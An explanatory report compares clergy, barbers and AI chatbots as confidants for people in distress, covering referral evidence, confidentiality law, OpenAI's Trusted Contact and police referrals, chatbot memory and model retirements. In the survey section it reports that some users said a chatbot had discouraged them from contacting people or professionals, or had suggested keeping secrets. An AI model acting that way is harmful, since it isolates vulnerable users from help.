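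Post (2024), in *Poll*, describes a guide from the American Psychiatric Association's foundation that advises faith leaders to keep a list of qualified professionals and to consider a referral when problems do not improve meaningfully after six to eight sessions. People who consulted clergy in 1990–92 averaged 5.7 visits a year. Many of them would have stopped coming before the rule applied, so a minister who relied on it alone would refer too late. The guide also names other grounds for referral, including prolonged grief and family dysfunction.

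### Training people to refer

*Gatekeeper training* teaches people without clinical qualifications to spot someone at risk and direct them to help. Clergy could clearly use such training. Farrell and Goebert cite a survey of nearly 2,000 Methodist pastors in which only 25% felt seminary had contributed significantly to their competence as counsellors. Three-quarters of the pastors in Payne's study wanted more training on depression.

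Whether training produces more referrals is much less clear, because evaluators usually measure something else. Blalock and Dew report that trainee psychiatrists and seminary students in South Carolina had better opinions of each other's role after taking a course together. The evaluation of the Glasgow workshop for hairdressing students measured confidence. The Bexley scheme did record referrals, and its trained barbers and stylists signposted in about one in seven recorded conversations. But without a count from before the training, nobody can say how much of this the training caused.

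Payne worries that a short course could reduce referrals by making pastors overconfident. Among pastors with some secular college education but no degree, 92% thought the pastor was the best person to talk to about depression, compared with 70% of those with no secular education and 75% of those with a bachelor's degree. This is weak evidence for the worry, because the college courses could have been in business or engineering, and only 20% of the pastors Payne approached took part.

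By contrast, Payne found that 86% of pastors with training in pastoral counselling endorsed referral to a mental health center, compared with 74% of those without it, although the difference was not statistically significant. Payne called for controlled studies of short courses. To show an effect on referral, these studies would have to count the people who reach a clinic as well as test what the pastors know.

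### What happens after a chatbot suggests help

Chatbots seem to suggest professional help readily, but it is harder to establish whether anybody acts on the suggestion. The most direct evidence comes from Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*. They studied Reddit posts about AI and distress, turned the themes into a questionnaire, and gave it to 202 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

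Everyone in the survey had used an AI chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had recently had a mental health problem, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm, a stay in a psychiatric unit or symptoms of a diagnosed condition. About half had wished to be dead or thought about killing themselves during the year. Of the respondents, 71% were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, and only 15% had received no professional care in the past year.

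Their reasons for turning to AI partly explain why a referral might not work. The most common, which 62% selected, was not wanting to burden or worry another person, while 53% worried about being judged or misunderstood. Fewer said that professional support was unaffordable (31%) or not available soon enough (29%). One in five feared what might happen if they told a professional. One of them had nobody to watch their husband, who had Alzheimer's, if they were hospitalized, and a helpline number would not solve that problem.

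Among participants, 89% said a chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support at least rarely. Of those who had received the suggestion, 80% thought chatbots should make it, 18% said it depended on the situation, and 2% were against it. The paper's text gives 97.9% approval, which appears to leave out everyone who answered "it depends". People who received the suggestion more often were not detectably more likely to report contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were more clearly associated with contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49).

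The odds of an event are the number of people it happens to divided by the number it does not happen to. Suppose 20 of 60 people call a friend when their chatbot never suggested it. Their odds of calling are 20 to 40, or 0.5. If 30 of another 60 people call when their chatbot did suggest it, their odds are 30 to 30, or 1. The odds ratio is 1 divided by 0.5, which is 2. The odds are twice as high in the second group, although the share of people who called is 50%, compared with 33% in the first.

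An odds ratio of 1.09 would raise the same 33% share to 35%, and the ends of its confidence interval would put the share at 25% or 48%. The survey therefore detected no association, but it was too small to rule out a useful benefit or some harm.

This example uses yes-or-no answers, but the survey used five-point scales. Participants rated how often a chatbot made each suggestion, from "never" to "almost every time", and how much they agreed with statements about what happened next, such as having contacted a professional. Varadarajan and colleagues do not state what change in these ratings their odds ratios describe. If 2.00 refers to one step in frequency, a four-step increase, from "never" to "almost every time", would multiply the odds by 16. If it compares people who received the suggestion with people who did not, the odds only double. The figure does not show that a chatbot's suggestion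 doubles the number of people who call a friend.

There is a larger problem with reading cause into either result. The survey was cross-sectional, meaning that it asked about everything at one time, and participants were recalling up to a year of conversations with various chatbots. Several things other than the suggestions could have produced the pattern:

- People with close friends probably mention them to a chatbot, which then has someone to suggest. They would also be more likely to call a friend without any prompting.
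- Chatbots may recommend professionals most often to people who keep refusing to see one, which would hide a real benefit to others.
- Someone already in therapy may report contacting a professional because they had an appointment on Thursday. Being in therapy was the strongest predictor of contact, with an odds ratio of 2.33.

In the survey, suggestions to contact a friend or relative were more strongly associated with contacting a professional than suggestions to seek professional help were. Perhaps friends help people make the appointment or drive them there. If so, a chatbot could do more good by helping someone write a message to a sister than by repeating a hotline number, and Varadarajan and colleagues propose testing roughly this kind of help. However, sociable people may simply be more willing to contact anyone, and confiding in a relative is not always safe.

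People at risk disagree about whether a chatbot should hand them to a human. Participants ranked six possible replies to a user who says they are thinking about suicide. The top-ranked reply overall acknowledged the user and then showed standard crisis resources. Of the participants, 22% ranked immediate connection to a human first and 25% ranked it last.

The researchers also scored how strongly each participant preferred crisis resources or a human connection to continued conversation, on a scale where 3 is the strongest possible preference and 0 is none. People without suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged 1.30, and those with such thoughts averaged 0.54. People with two or more markers of risk averaged 0.07, close to no preference. These answers suggest that some of the people a handoff is meant for would resist it, but they concern a hypothetical conversation and cannot show which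 reply would keep someone safe.

Some users may be turning to chatbots instead of professionals. Among participants who were not in care, 81% agreed that AI substituted for some support they would otherwise seek, compared with 56% of those in care. Sixteen percent said AI was their only source of mental health support, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The survey cannot show whether AI had replaced other help or filled a gap where there was none. Fourteen percent of participants said a chatbot had at least rarely discouraged them from talking to other people or professionals, or had suggested keeping something secret from those people.

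Nevertheless, 75% of participants found the conversations helpful or relieving often or very often. Participants with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as the others, but more reliance on AI and more harmful experiences with it.

### A chatbot that submits the referral

NHS Talking Therapies, a free public service in England for depression and anxiety, lets people refer themselves without seeing a doctor first. Several of its local services have added a chatbot called Limbic Access to the websites where people ask for treatment, and *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* describes how it works.

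The chatbot first collects what the service needs to accept a referral, including contact details and answers about eligibility. It then gives the person standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and how much their symptoms interfere with work and social life. Services do not usually collect these scores at referral. The chatbot attaches everything to the person's referral record. This is a handoff because the software makes the first contact with the service, so the person does not have to phone anyone.

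There is some evidence that the chatbot brings more people in. *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19* cites a finding by Habicht and colleagues that it increased referrals overall, particularly among minority groups such as bisexual and non-binary people. People from gender minorities especially valued the absence of a human, because they could ask for help without fearing judgment or discrimination. Having to go through a receptionist or pastor, however kind or well connected, might have deterred them.

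This evidence is limited to people who were already on a therapy service's website and so had already decided to look for therapy. A man telling a pastor or ChatGPT about his sleepless nights may not have considered it. Limbic Access makes the last step toward therapy easier, but it does not have to persuade anyone to start looking. It is also a commercial product, and some of the researchers who evaluated it had developed and sold it.

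### From a suggestion to a first appointment

More referrals help only if people attend. According to *Short-Form Psychoeducation Videos*, 1.8 million people were referred to NHS Talking Therapies in 2023, 1.2 million attended a first session, and fewer than 700,000 attended a second. The first session is an assessment, so patients don't meet the therapist who will treat them until the second.

These figures give a rough picture of what happens to 100 people when a pastor suggests getting help and offers to phone the service with them on the spot, compared with when a chatbot suggests it and shows them a telephone number. Only the attendance rate in the last row comes from data. The other numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the rates at each step multiply together.

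| | Pastor who makes the call | Chatbot that shows a number |
|---|---|---|
| People who hear the suggestion | 100 | 100 |
| People who agree to try it (assumed) | 60 | 60 |
| People whose referral reaches the service (assumed) | 60 | 20 |
| People who attend a first appointment (two-thirds of referrals) | 40 | 13 |

The table uses the same figure, 60, for the number of people willing to seek help in both cases. That is slightly below the result of a poll for the American Psychiatric Association, in which 68% of Americans who belong to a religious community said they would be likely to seek mental health care if a religious leader there recommended it. Sixty may be too high for the chatbot. The chatbot's figure of 20 is based on the assumption that a third of willing people phone by themselves. At the English rate of attendance, at most 23 of the pastor's people and 8 of the chatbot's would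 reach a second session.

On these assumptions, the pastor's advantage comes entirely from people who agree to get help but never make the call. If half of the willing people phoned by themselves, the chatbot's total would rise from 13 to 20. If the chatbot could submit the referral during the conversation, as Limbic Access does, it would match the pastor's 40. The pastor's total could also be lower than 40, because some people who agree to let the pastor phone for them will miss the appointment.

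The comparison changes again if it starts with 100 people who confide, because many of them may never hear a suggestion to seek help. If the chatbot suggested help to 89 of them, the share from Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, about 12 would reach a first appointment. A pastor who offered to phone for only 10 of the 100, in line with the studies from before 1986, would get 4 people there. To match the chatbot, the pastor would have to make the offer to about 30.

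## Confidentiality and alerting others

A pastor who phones a clinic while a troubled man sits in the office has the man's permission to pass on what he said. But a woman may tell her priest that her husband is hurting their son, or a teenager may tell a chatbot that he wants to shoot someone, and neither wants anyone else to know. A *third-party alert* means telling someone else that the person confiding, or another person, may be in danger. Advisors who never give such alerts may leave people at risk, but people may stop confiding if advisors give them too readily.

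Custom, law and technology protect secrets in different ways. A barber keeps his customers' secrets by custom, and if he repeats them he mainly risks losing customers. Privilege is a legal rule that keeps certain confidential conversations out of court. Data security consists of the passwords, encryption and staff rules that keep outsiders away from stored records. One protection does not guarantee the others. For example, a priest can repeat a privileged conversation to friends, and a company can give a court records that it has kept safe from hackers.

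### Clergy privilege and the duty to report

The Catholic Church forbids priests to reveal anything they hear in confession. This rule, the *seal of confession*, has no exceptions, and a priest who breaks it faces excommunication. But church rules do not bind the courts, so a priest can lawfully refuse to testify only if he also has a legal privilege.

Ann Murphy, a law professor at Gonzaga University, traces the American history of the priest-penitent privilege in Religion Unplugged's *Washington State Settles Law That Tested Limits Of 'Priest-Penitent' Privilege* (2025). In 1813, a New York court excused a Catholic priest from testifying about stolen jewelry, which he had apparently made a parishioner return after hearing about the theft in confession. Four years later, another New York court refused a Protestant minister the same protection because his church had no seal of confession.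 The state legislature extended the privilege to all ministers in 1828.

Privilege lets a priest refuse to answer a court's questions, but a *mandatory reporting* law requires him to contact the authorities without being asked. American states began passing these laws in the 1960s to protect children from abuse, and many included an exemption for what clergy hear in confidence.

The Children's Bureau's *Clergy as Mandatory Reporters of Child Abuse and Neglect*, a federal summary of state laws as of May 2023, shows how common the exemption is. About 29 states named clergy among the people who must report, and another 16 required "any person" to report. The reporting laws of 33 states recognized a privilege for at least some pastoral conversations. Seven states denied the privilege in abuse cases, although Tennessee denied it only for sexual abuse. The reporting laws of the other ten did not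 address it.

In May 2025, Washington State passed a law, SB 5375, that added clergy to its list of mandatory reporters and made no exception for confession. Catholic and Orthodox clergy sued, and the US Department of Justice intervened on their side, claiming that the law discriminated against Catholics. A federal judge issued a preliminary injunction in July, days before the law was due to take effect (Kalmbacher, 2025, *'Clergy were explicitly singled out'*).

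The two sides settled in October 2025. According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, clergy remain mandatory reporters, but prosecutors will not enforce the duty for information that clergy learn solely through confession or its equivalent in other faiths. So a Washington priest who sees bruises on a child at a church picnic must report them, but one who hears about the abuse only in confession does not have to. Religion Unplugged points out that doctors and spouses in Washington, who also have a legal privilege, must still report child abuse.

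Keeping a confession secret can allow abuse to continue. In Arizona, a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints confessed to his bishop in 2011 that he was sexually abusing his children. The bishop later told police that church officials had instructed him not to report it, because they believed state law required him to keep the confession secret. The church excommunicated the man in 2013, but the abuse continued until 2017, when investigators found footage of it online, according to Axios' *Lawsuit against Mormon church moves forward in sexual abuse case* (2025).

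Arizona law lets clergy withhold a report when this is "reasonable and necessary" under their religious doctrine. An appeals court revived the children's lawsuit in 2025, but the state's Supreme Court sided with the church in July 2026. According to MinistryWatch, it held that courts generally may not examine how a clergy member applied doctrine in deciding to withhold a report, unless there was fraud or collusion for secular purposes. This leaves much of the decision to the clergy member.

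The dispute extends beyond the United States. A law that takes effect in England in 2027 will require people who work or volunteer with children to report sexual abuse. Premier Christian News' *New law says clergy 'not legally bound to report' disclosures of abuse* reports that the duty will not cover confession, because hearing confession does not count as a "regulated activity". The Home Office still says the law has no religious exemptions. French legislators withdrew a clause that would have required priests to report what they heard in confession, according to The Catholic Herald's *French MPs drop bid to breach seal of confession* (2026).

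### Therapists, barbers and gossip

Therapists have a privilege too, but in many American states they also have a duty to protect people whom a patient threatens. This duty comes from a killing in California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a woman the psychologist could have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

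In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the circumstances, that could mean warning the potential victim, calling the police or taking some other step. Other states have since adopted their own versions, some of which only permit therapists to act rather than requiring it.

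A barber has neither the privilege nor the *Tarasoff* duty. A court can order him to repeat what a customer told him, and he usually breaks no law if he keeps quiet about a customer's threat against a neighbour. He must, however, report child abuse in the states that require "any person" to do so.

In a small community, secrets probably escape through gossip far more often than through the courts, although nobody tracks this. If a barber mentions a customer whose wife has gone back to her mother's, half the shop may know whom he means, even without a name. Gossip also tends to reach the people whose opinion matters most to the person who confided, such as in-laws and employers. An AI company employee who reads the same story in another country has probably never met any of them. A chatbot may well be the safer choice for someone who mainly fears embarrassment at home, and fear of judgment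 was a common reason for turning to AI in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey.

### Who can read or obtain a chat

A conversation in a pastor's office usually leaves no record beyond the two people's memories, whereas a chatbot conversation leaves a transcript that the company may store and the user may keep.

The leading American ruling on whether such transcripts are privileged is that of Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out a possible defence after learning that he was under investigation. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers argued that the attorney-client privilege covered them. Judge Jed Rakoff disagreed for three reasons:

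- Claude is not a lawyer, so these were not communications between a client and his lawyer.
- The exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy at the time let the company collect what users typed and what Claude answered, train its models on both, and disclose data to third parties, including government regulators.
- Heppner had consulted Claude on his own initiative, not at his lawyers' direction, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice.

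The agents got the documents from Heppner's home, so stricter security at Anthropic would not have kept prosecutors from getting them.

The ruling does not directly cover someone who tells a chatbot about an affair or a relapse into drinking. But Rakoff also wrote that all recognized privileges require "a trusting human relationship", a phrase he took from Robbins's *Against an AI Privilege*. If other courts accept that reasoning, a confession to a chatbot will not be privileged in the way a confession to a priest is. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that the decision left several questions open, including how a different privacy policy or a non-public AI system would affect the result. It also contrasts the ruling with one in Michigan, but that case involved a person who used ChatGPT while representing themselves in court, so it is of little help to people who were looking for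 comfort.

Users can also be drawn into lawsuits between other parties. *AI Conversations Feel Private. Could They Be Privileged?* (Ward, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that it might otherwise have deleted at users' request. Users therefore could not be sure that conversations they had deleted, such as one about a miscarriage, were gone.

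OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an "AI privilege", arguing that people confide in chatbots much as they do in doctors, lawyers and therapists. Critics reply that existing privileges protect defined professional relationships, in which the professional owes a duty of confidentiality and answers to an institution, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* explains. Robbins considers such a privilege premature under current conditions. The privacy scholar Peter Swire told Quartz, for *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, that he could imagine a privilege in limited circumstances where a chatbot was clearly announced to be acting as a lawyer or doctor.

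Altman's argument has some merit, because a person's need for privacy does not depend on who is listening. But OpenAI is a defendant, and a broad privilege could keep evidence from people who sue it. A privilege would also restrict only what courts can obtain, so the company's staff could still read chats or tell someone about them unless the law separately forbade it.

### Trusted Contact

OpenAI began doing this by invitation in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that works as follows:

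1. The user nominates one other adult, such as a friend or relative, in ChatGPT's settings.
2. The nominee receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. If the nominee declines, the user can choose someone else.
3. Automated systems look for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. When they detect it, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person.
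4. A small team of trained staff reviews the case. OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact receives an email, text message or app notification.

The notice gives the general reason for concern and links to advice on difficult conversations, but contains no transcript or details of the chat. As quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, it tells the contact that the user "may be going through a difficult time" and encourages them to check in. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

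The feature extends an earlier one that can alert a parent or guardian with a linked account when a teenager shows signs of acute distress. Adults choose their own contact, but a teenager's alert goes to the linked parent or guardian. This is reasonable for most families but potentially dangerous for a teenager who is in distress because of what a parent is doing.

Suppose instead that a man tells his pastor he has thought about killing himself, and the pastor phones the man's sister, perhaps without asking him. The pastor may know that she lives nearby and that the man's brother would shout at him, but he may also be wrong about the family. With Trusted Contact, the man chooses the contact in advance, when he is probably calmer, and he knows who may be told. That is an advantage over leaving the choice to the pastor, but the man's choice can go out of date. The contact may be a girlfriend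 who left him last week, and the breakup may be why he is in danger.

The pastor can tell the sister that her brother has been drinking, that he has sleeping pills in the house and that someone should go round tonight. The contact who receives OpenAI's notice has to find this out, possibly from a man who denies that anything is wrong. Leaving out the details protects the user's privacy and may make people more willing to enrol, but it makes the alert harder to act on.

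The pastor can also phone the sister again the next morning, though he may not, since some pastors lose track of people. OpenAI's description of Trusted Contact includes no step after the notice for checking whether the contact read it, reached the user or called for help.

OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for how many people have enrolled, how many notices turned out to be unnecessary or how many people came to harm without one. The company acknowledges that a notice may not always reflect what someone is experiencing. Such mistakes are hard to avoid, because serious danger is rare even among people who talk about suicide. An invented example shows why. Suppose 100,000 users have enrolled and 100 of them are in serious danger in a given week:

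- The software flags 90 of those 100, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 people.
- The reviewers confirm 81 of the 90 genuine cases and dismiss nine-tenths of the false ones, which leaves about 100.
- OpenAI sends about 181 notices, more than half of them about people who were not in serious danger, and misses 19 people who were.

A false alarm that leads a friend to phone may do no harm and could even be welcome, but repeated false alarms could lead contacts to ignore the next one. According to OpenAI figures that Engadget cites, suicidal thoughts come up in the chats of over a million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, so even low error rates could affect many people if enrolment became common.

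### Alerts to police: Tumbler Ridge

Trusted Contact covers users who may harm themselves. When a user seems likely to harm others, OpenAI may contact the police whether or not the user consents. Its handling of one such case became a political issue in Canada after a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight victims died, five of them pupils at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026).

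OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account more than seven months earlier. Its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not contact police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

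*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a McGill University memo to the Canadian government, reports that OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations several times and that employees debated whether to alert the police. The company's leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold.

The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account and gave it to the police. Closing an account stops the conversations on that account, but it doesn't warn the people around the user, and it can leave the company knowing less about what the user does next.

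O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not mention a target, a method and a time in the same chat. She said mental health and behavioural experts now helped assess difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use. She wrote that the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria.

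O'Leary wrote in late February that work on the new criteria had begun "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of them were in place before the shooting. If so, reviewing again the accounts OpenAI had already banned might have led to a referral in time. Solomon later said OpenAI would apply its new standards retroactively, but the company did not specifically confirm this when asked, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

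Outsiders cannot easily judge the original decision without the conversations. In September 2026 the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it said were exchanges between the shooter and ChatGPT, but The Canadian Press notes that it did not disclose its sources. No one can be sure that a referral would have prevented the attack, either. In the *Tarasoff* case the psychologist called the police, but they released the man who went on to kill Tarasoff.

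OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. That is about one referral for every 4.5 million of the 900 million weekly users OpenAI claimed early in the year. The total does not show whether referrals are increasing, how many concerned a real threat, or how many sent armed officers to the home of someone who was only writing fiction. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. That report could answer some of these questions if it includes outcomes as well as totals.

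### Whether more alerting is safer

After a case like Tumbler Ridge, people understandably want advisors and companies to alert others sooner. The usual objection is that people who expect an alert will stop confiding, so nobody will learn of the danger. The strength of this objection depends on who is in danger and what the advisor would do with the secret.

The reply is weakest when an abuser confesses. If the man in Arizona had expected his bishop to call the police, he might never have confessed, but his children would have been no worse off, since the abuse went on for six years after his confession. Keeping such confessions secret protects children only if clergy use them to stop the abuse, for example by persuading the abuser to turn himself in. Some clergy surely try, but there seem to be no figures on how often they succeed. The reply is stronger when the person confiding is the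 victim, who may have only one adult they are willing to tell.

For suicidal people, deterrence could do more damage, because talking may itself help and may be the first step toward treatment. In another invented example, 80 of 100 suicidal people confide in an advisor who never alerts anyone, and talking keeps 10% of them, or 8 people, from harm. If alerts raised that share to 15%, alerting would still protect fewer people overall if it deterred more than about a third of the 80 from confiding. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a large deterrent effect is plausible, because the people at higher risk in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey were less keen on being passed to a human.

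The most direct evidence on violence against others concerns therapists. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that introduced duties to warn at different times, and estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have avoided treatment or held back their violent thoughts, and therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The estimate deserves some scepticism, because the states may have differed in other ways, and 5% of all homicides is a lot to attribute to what patients do or don't tell therapists. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a lower threshold for warning others saves lives.

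Trusted Contact should deter people less than police referrals do, since users opt in, choose the recipient and receive a warning before anything is sent. But people who most fear an alert can choose not to enrol. Police referrals cover everyone who uses ChatGPT, but a user who knows about them can move to a chatbot that nobody monitors, such as one running on a home computer. OpenAI could measure part of the deterrent effect by checking whether users who see the Trusted Contact warning keep talking about suicide, change the subject or stop using ChatGPT.

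## Continuity of the relationship

A pastor deciding whether to phone a man's sister has more information if he has known the man for ten years than if they met last week. After ten years, the pastor knows how the man talks when he is well and may have helped him through a bad winter before. This continuity has several parts, and an advisor can have some without the others.

Health researchers usually follow a division that Haggerty and colleagues proposed in 2003, which *Continuity of Care Across Hospital-to-Community Transitions* summarizes:

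- *Informational continuity* means that whoever is helping now knows what happened before, understands the person's circumstances and preferences, and uses that knowledge.
- *Management continuity* means that everyone involved works to a consistent plan and adjusts it as the person's needs change.
- *Relational continuity* means that the person has a lasting relationship with the same helper.

Two people can know each other for a long time without having much of a relationship. A man could go to the same barber for twenty years and only ever discuss football. *Revisiting the four core functions (4Cs) of primary care* distinguishes care from one practitioner over a set period from an ongoing relationship in which the quality of the contacts matters more than their number.

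Embedded advisors often have a fourth kind of continuity, *observation between consultations*. A doctor usually sees patients only at appointments. A priest may also see his parishioners at Mass, at funerals and outside the school, and may notice that one has stopped coming or has begun to smell of drink.

### How long clergy stay

*Views of Catholic Priests Regarding Causes, Treatments and Psychosocial Consequences* (Magliano, Citarelli and Affuso, 2020) surveyed 559 priests in southern Italy, whose average age was 53. On average, they had been priests for 22.6 years and had lived in the area for 30.5 years, so many of them must have lived there before they were ordained. Almost 92% of those approached took part. However, the researchers chose the six church jurisdictions for being close to their university, so the figures may not hold for the rest of Italy.

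The survey also contains some evidence that priests could see how some people were doing between consultations, without an appointment. Of the priests, 93% knew of people with mental disorders who came to their church. More than half said such people came for individual support, 58% said they came to services, and 29% said they joined religious groups.

A priest who has lived in an area for thirty years has not necessarily served one parish for that long. The six jurisdictions covered 181 towns and villages, so a priest could change parish several times and still count as a long-term resident. Some churches move their clergy as a matter of policy. United Methodist bishops appoint ministers for a year at a time, and Catholic bishops in the United States may appoint parish priests for renewable six-year terms. A parishioner whose priests each served one six-year term would have five priests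 in thirty years. Counselling is also brief, averaging 5.7 visits a year in the American survey of 1990–92, so ministers probably learn most of what they know about someone through other contact.

### Evidence from family doctors

No study seems to have examined whether people do better with a minister they have known longer. The nearest evidence concerns family doctors. According to *Investigating the impact of primary care networks on continuity of care*, research on general practice links continuity to lower mortality and fewer unplanned hospital visits, and patients who trust a doctor they know may disclose more. *Continuity of care*, a 2025 study, cites similar findings on hospital admissions, deaths and use of emergency services.

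The analogy with clergy is imperfect because a doctor who knows a patient can spot a new symptom or avoid a drug that caused trouble last time, and a priest does neither. Some of the association may also exist because people who become seriously ill see more doctors and people with unstable lives change practices more often.

Doctors in the same practice usually share a patient's records, which is relevant to chatbots. Even a patient who sees a different doctor each time has a good deal of informational continuity, so if seeing the same doctor still helps, good records cannot be the whole explanation.

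### How chatbots remember

A language model consists largely of numbers, called *weights*, that its developer sets during training and that don't change when people talk to the model. Each time the user writes, the software passes the model a block of text, and the model produces a reply from that text. A chatbot can use something the user said last month only if the software includes it in that block. The *context window* is the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once.

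Chatbots commonly carry information from one conversation to the next in two ways. They save short notes, such as "has a sister in Leeds", and add them to later conversations. They also search past chats for passages that resemble the new message and add the closest matches to the current conversation.

Both methods can fail when it matters. Suppose a woman mentions in January that her husband pushed her down the stairs, and in June she asks for help planning a week alone with him in a remote cottage:

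- The software may have saved no note in January, or only that she had a fall.
- Her June message is about a holiday, so the search may return her old chats about holidays and miss the one about the stairs.
- If it has all been one very long conversation, January may no longer fit in the context window. The software may have replaced it with a summary that omits the stairs.

The chatbot's notes can also go out of date, so it might keep asking about a husband who has left. Clergy forget things too, but a priest who forgot where the woman worked would probably still remember the stairs.

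### When a company changes the chatbot

The company behind an AI confidant can also decide to change it. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, a model many ChatGPT users liked for its warmth. OpenAI removed it when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days, after protests. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT permanently on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). That share understates the demand, because people on free accounts could not choose the model. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users, so 0.1% could still mean several hundred thousand people.

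*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analysed 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the relationship, the most common reason. Another 31% cited the model's style or the quality of its replies. Only 11% mentioned personalized help or a shared history, which saved chats could preserve. The sample consists of campaigners, who posted about ten times each, and Wu classified the posts using GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the retired model.

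Some users thought of GPT-4o as a particular individual. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a user who had named a companion Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The study covered 1,482 posts from August 2025, and about 27% of them expressed this kind of attachment.

The protesters often called the newer models cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models, disputes the claim that the newer models had lost empathy. The protesters and the paper could both be partly right, since a reply can score well for empathy and still not sound like Rui.

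*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a Harvard study that compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two chatbot updates. The share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% in ChatGPT communities after the switch to GPT-5, and from 13% to 38% in communities for Replika, a companion app, after it removed erotic role-play in February 2023. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, 15% of those about ChatGPT and 20% of those about Replika also mentioned mental health. The researchers counted words and did not diagnose anyone, and people who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably more attached to it than most users.

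*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company disrupted its users' relationships with an AI.

| What the company changed | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew a companion, a model or the whole service | 11 | Soulmate, a companion app, closed |
| Limited how much users could chat or keep | 7 | Chai, in an experiment, cut the visible chat history to 14 days |
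| Limited what users could talk about | 5 | Character.AI restricted romantic conversations for teenagers |
| Replaced or updated the underlying model | 4 | A new model altered how Character.AI's characters behaved |
| Removed one way of reaching the companion | 2 | SpicyChat's iPhone app stopped working |
| Removed a feature | 1 | Replika ended erotic role-play |

For 19 of these cases, Do and colleagues could also track posts in related Reddit communities. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts increased as soon as the change took effect. Several of these increases were larger when the company had removed something users needed to keep the relationship going. The average probably exaggerates the effect of an ordinary update, because the researchers included only cases where users had lost access completely or where there was already evidence that they had reacted badly.

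Governments can cause such breaks too. On 15 July 2026, new Chinese rules took effect that forbid humanlike AI services to induce emotional dependence. The same day, at least two large platforms removed the companions that users had built, according to the 冷杉RECORD magazine feature *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer", 2026). Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, had been discussing dinner with her companion. When she told him to wait for her to come home, the app replied that the companion no longer existed. She had kept the relationship secret, so she had nobody to talk to about losing it.

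### What companies promise

Companies make firmer promises to software developers than to people who use their apps. OpenAI tells developers that it will normally give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. It gave only three months for the last dated versions of GPT-4o, which will shut down on 14 January 2027. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the schedule cites neither. ChatGPT users got 15 days' notice in 2026 and a general promise that OpenAI would be clear about what was changing and when.

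Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises developers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and most of the company's current models are guaranteed to stay available for about a year after release. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic also promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi points out that this promise would end if the company closed, and suggests arranging for others to take over the task.

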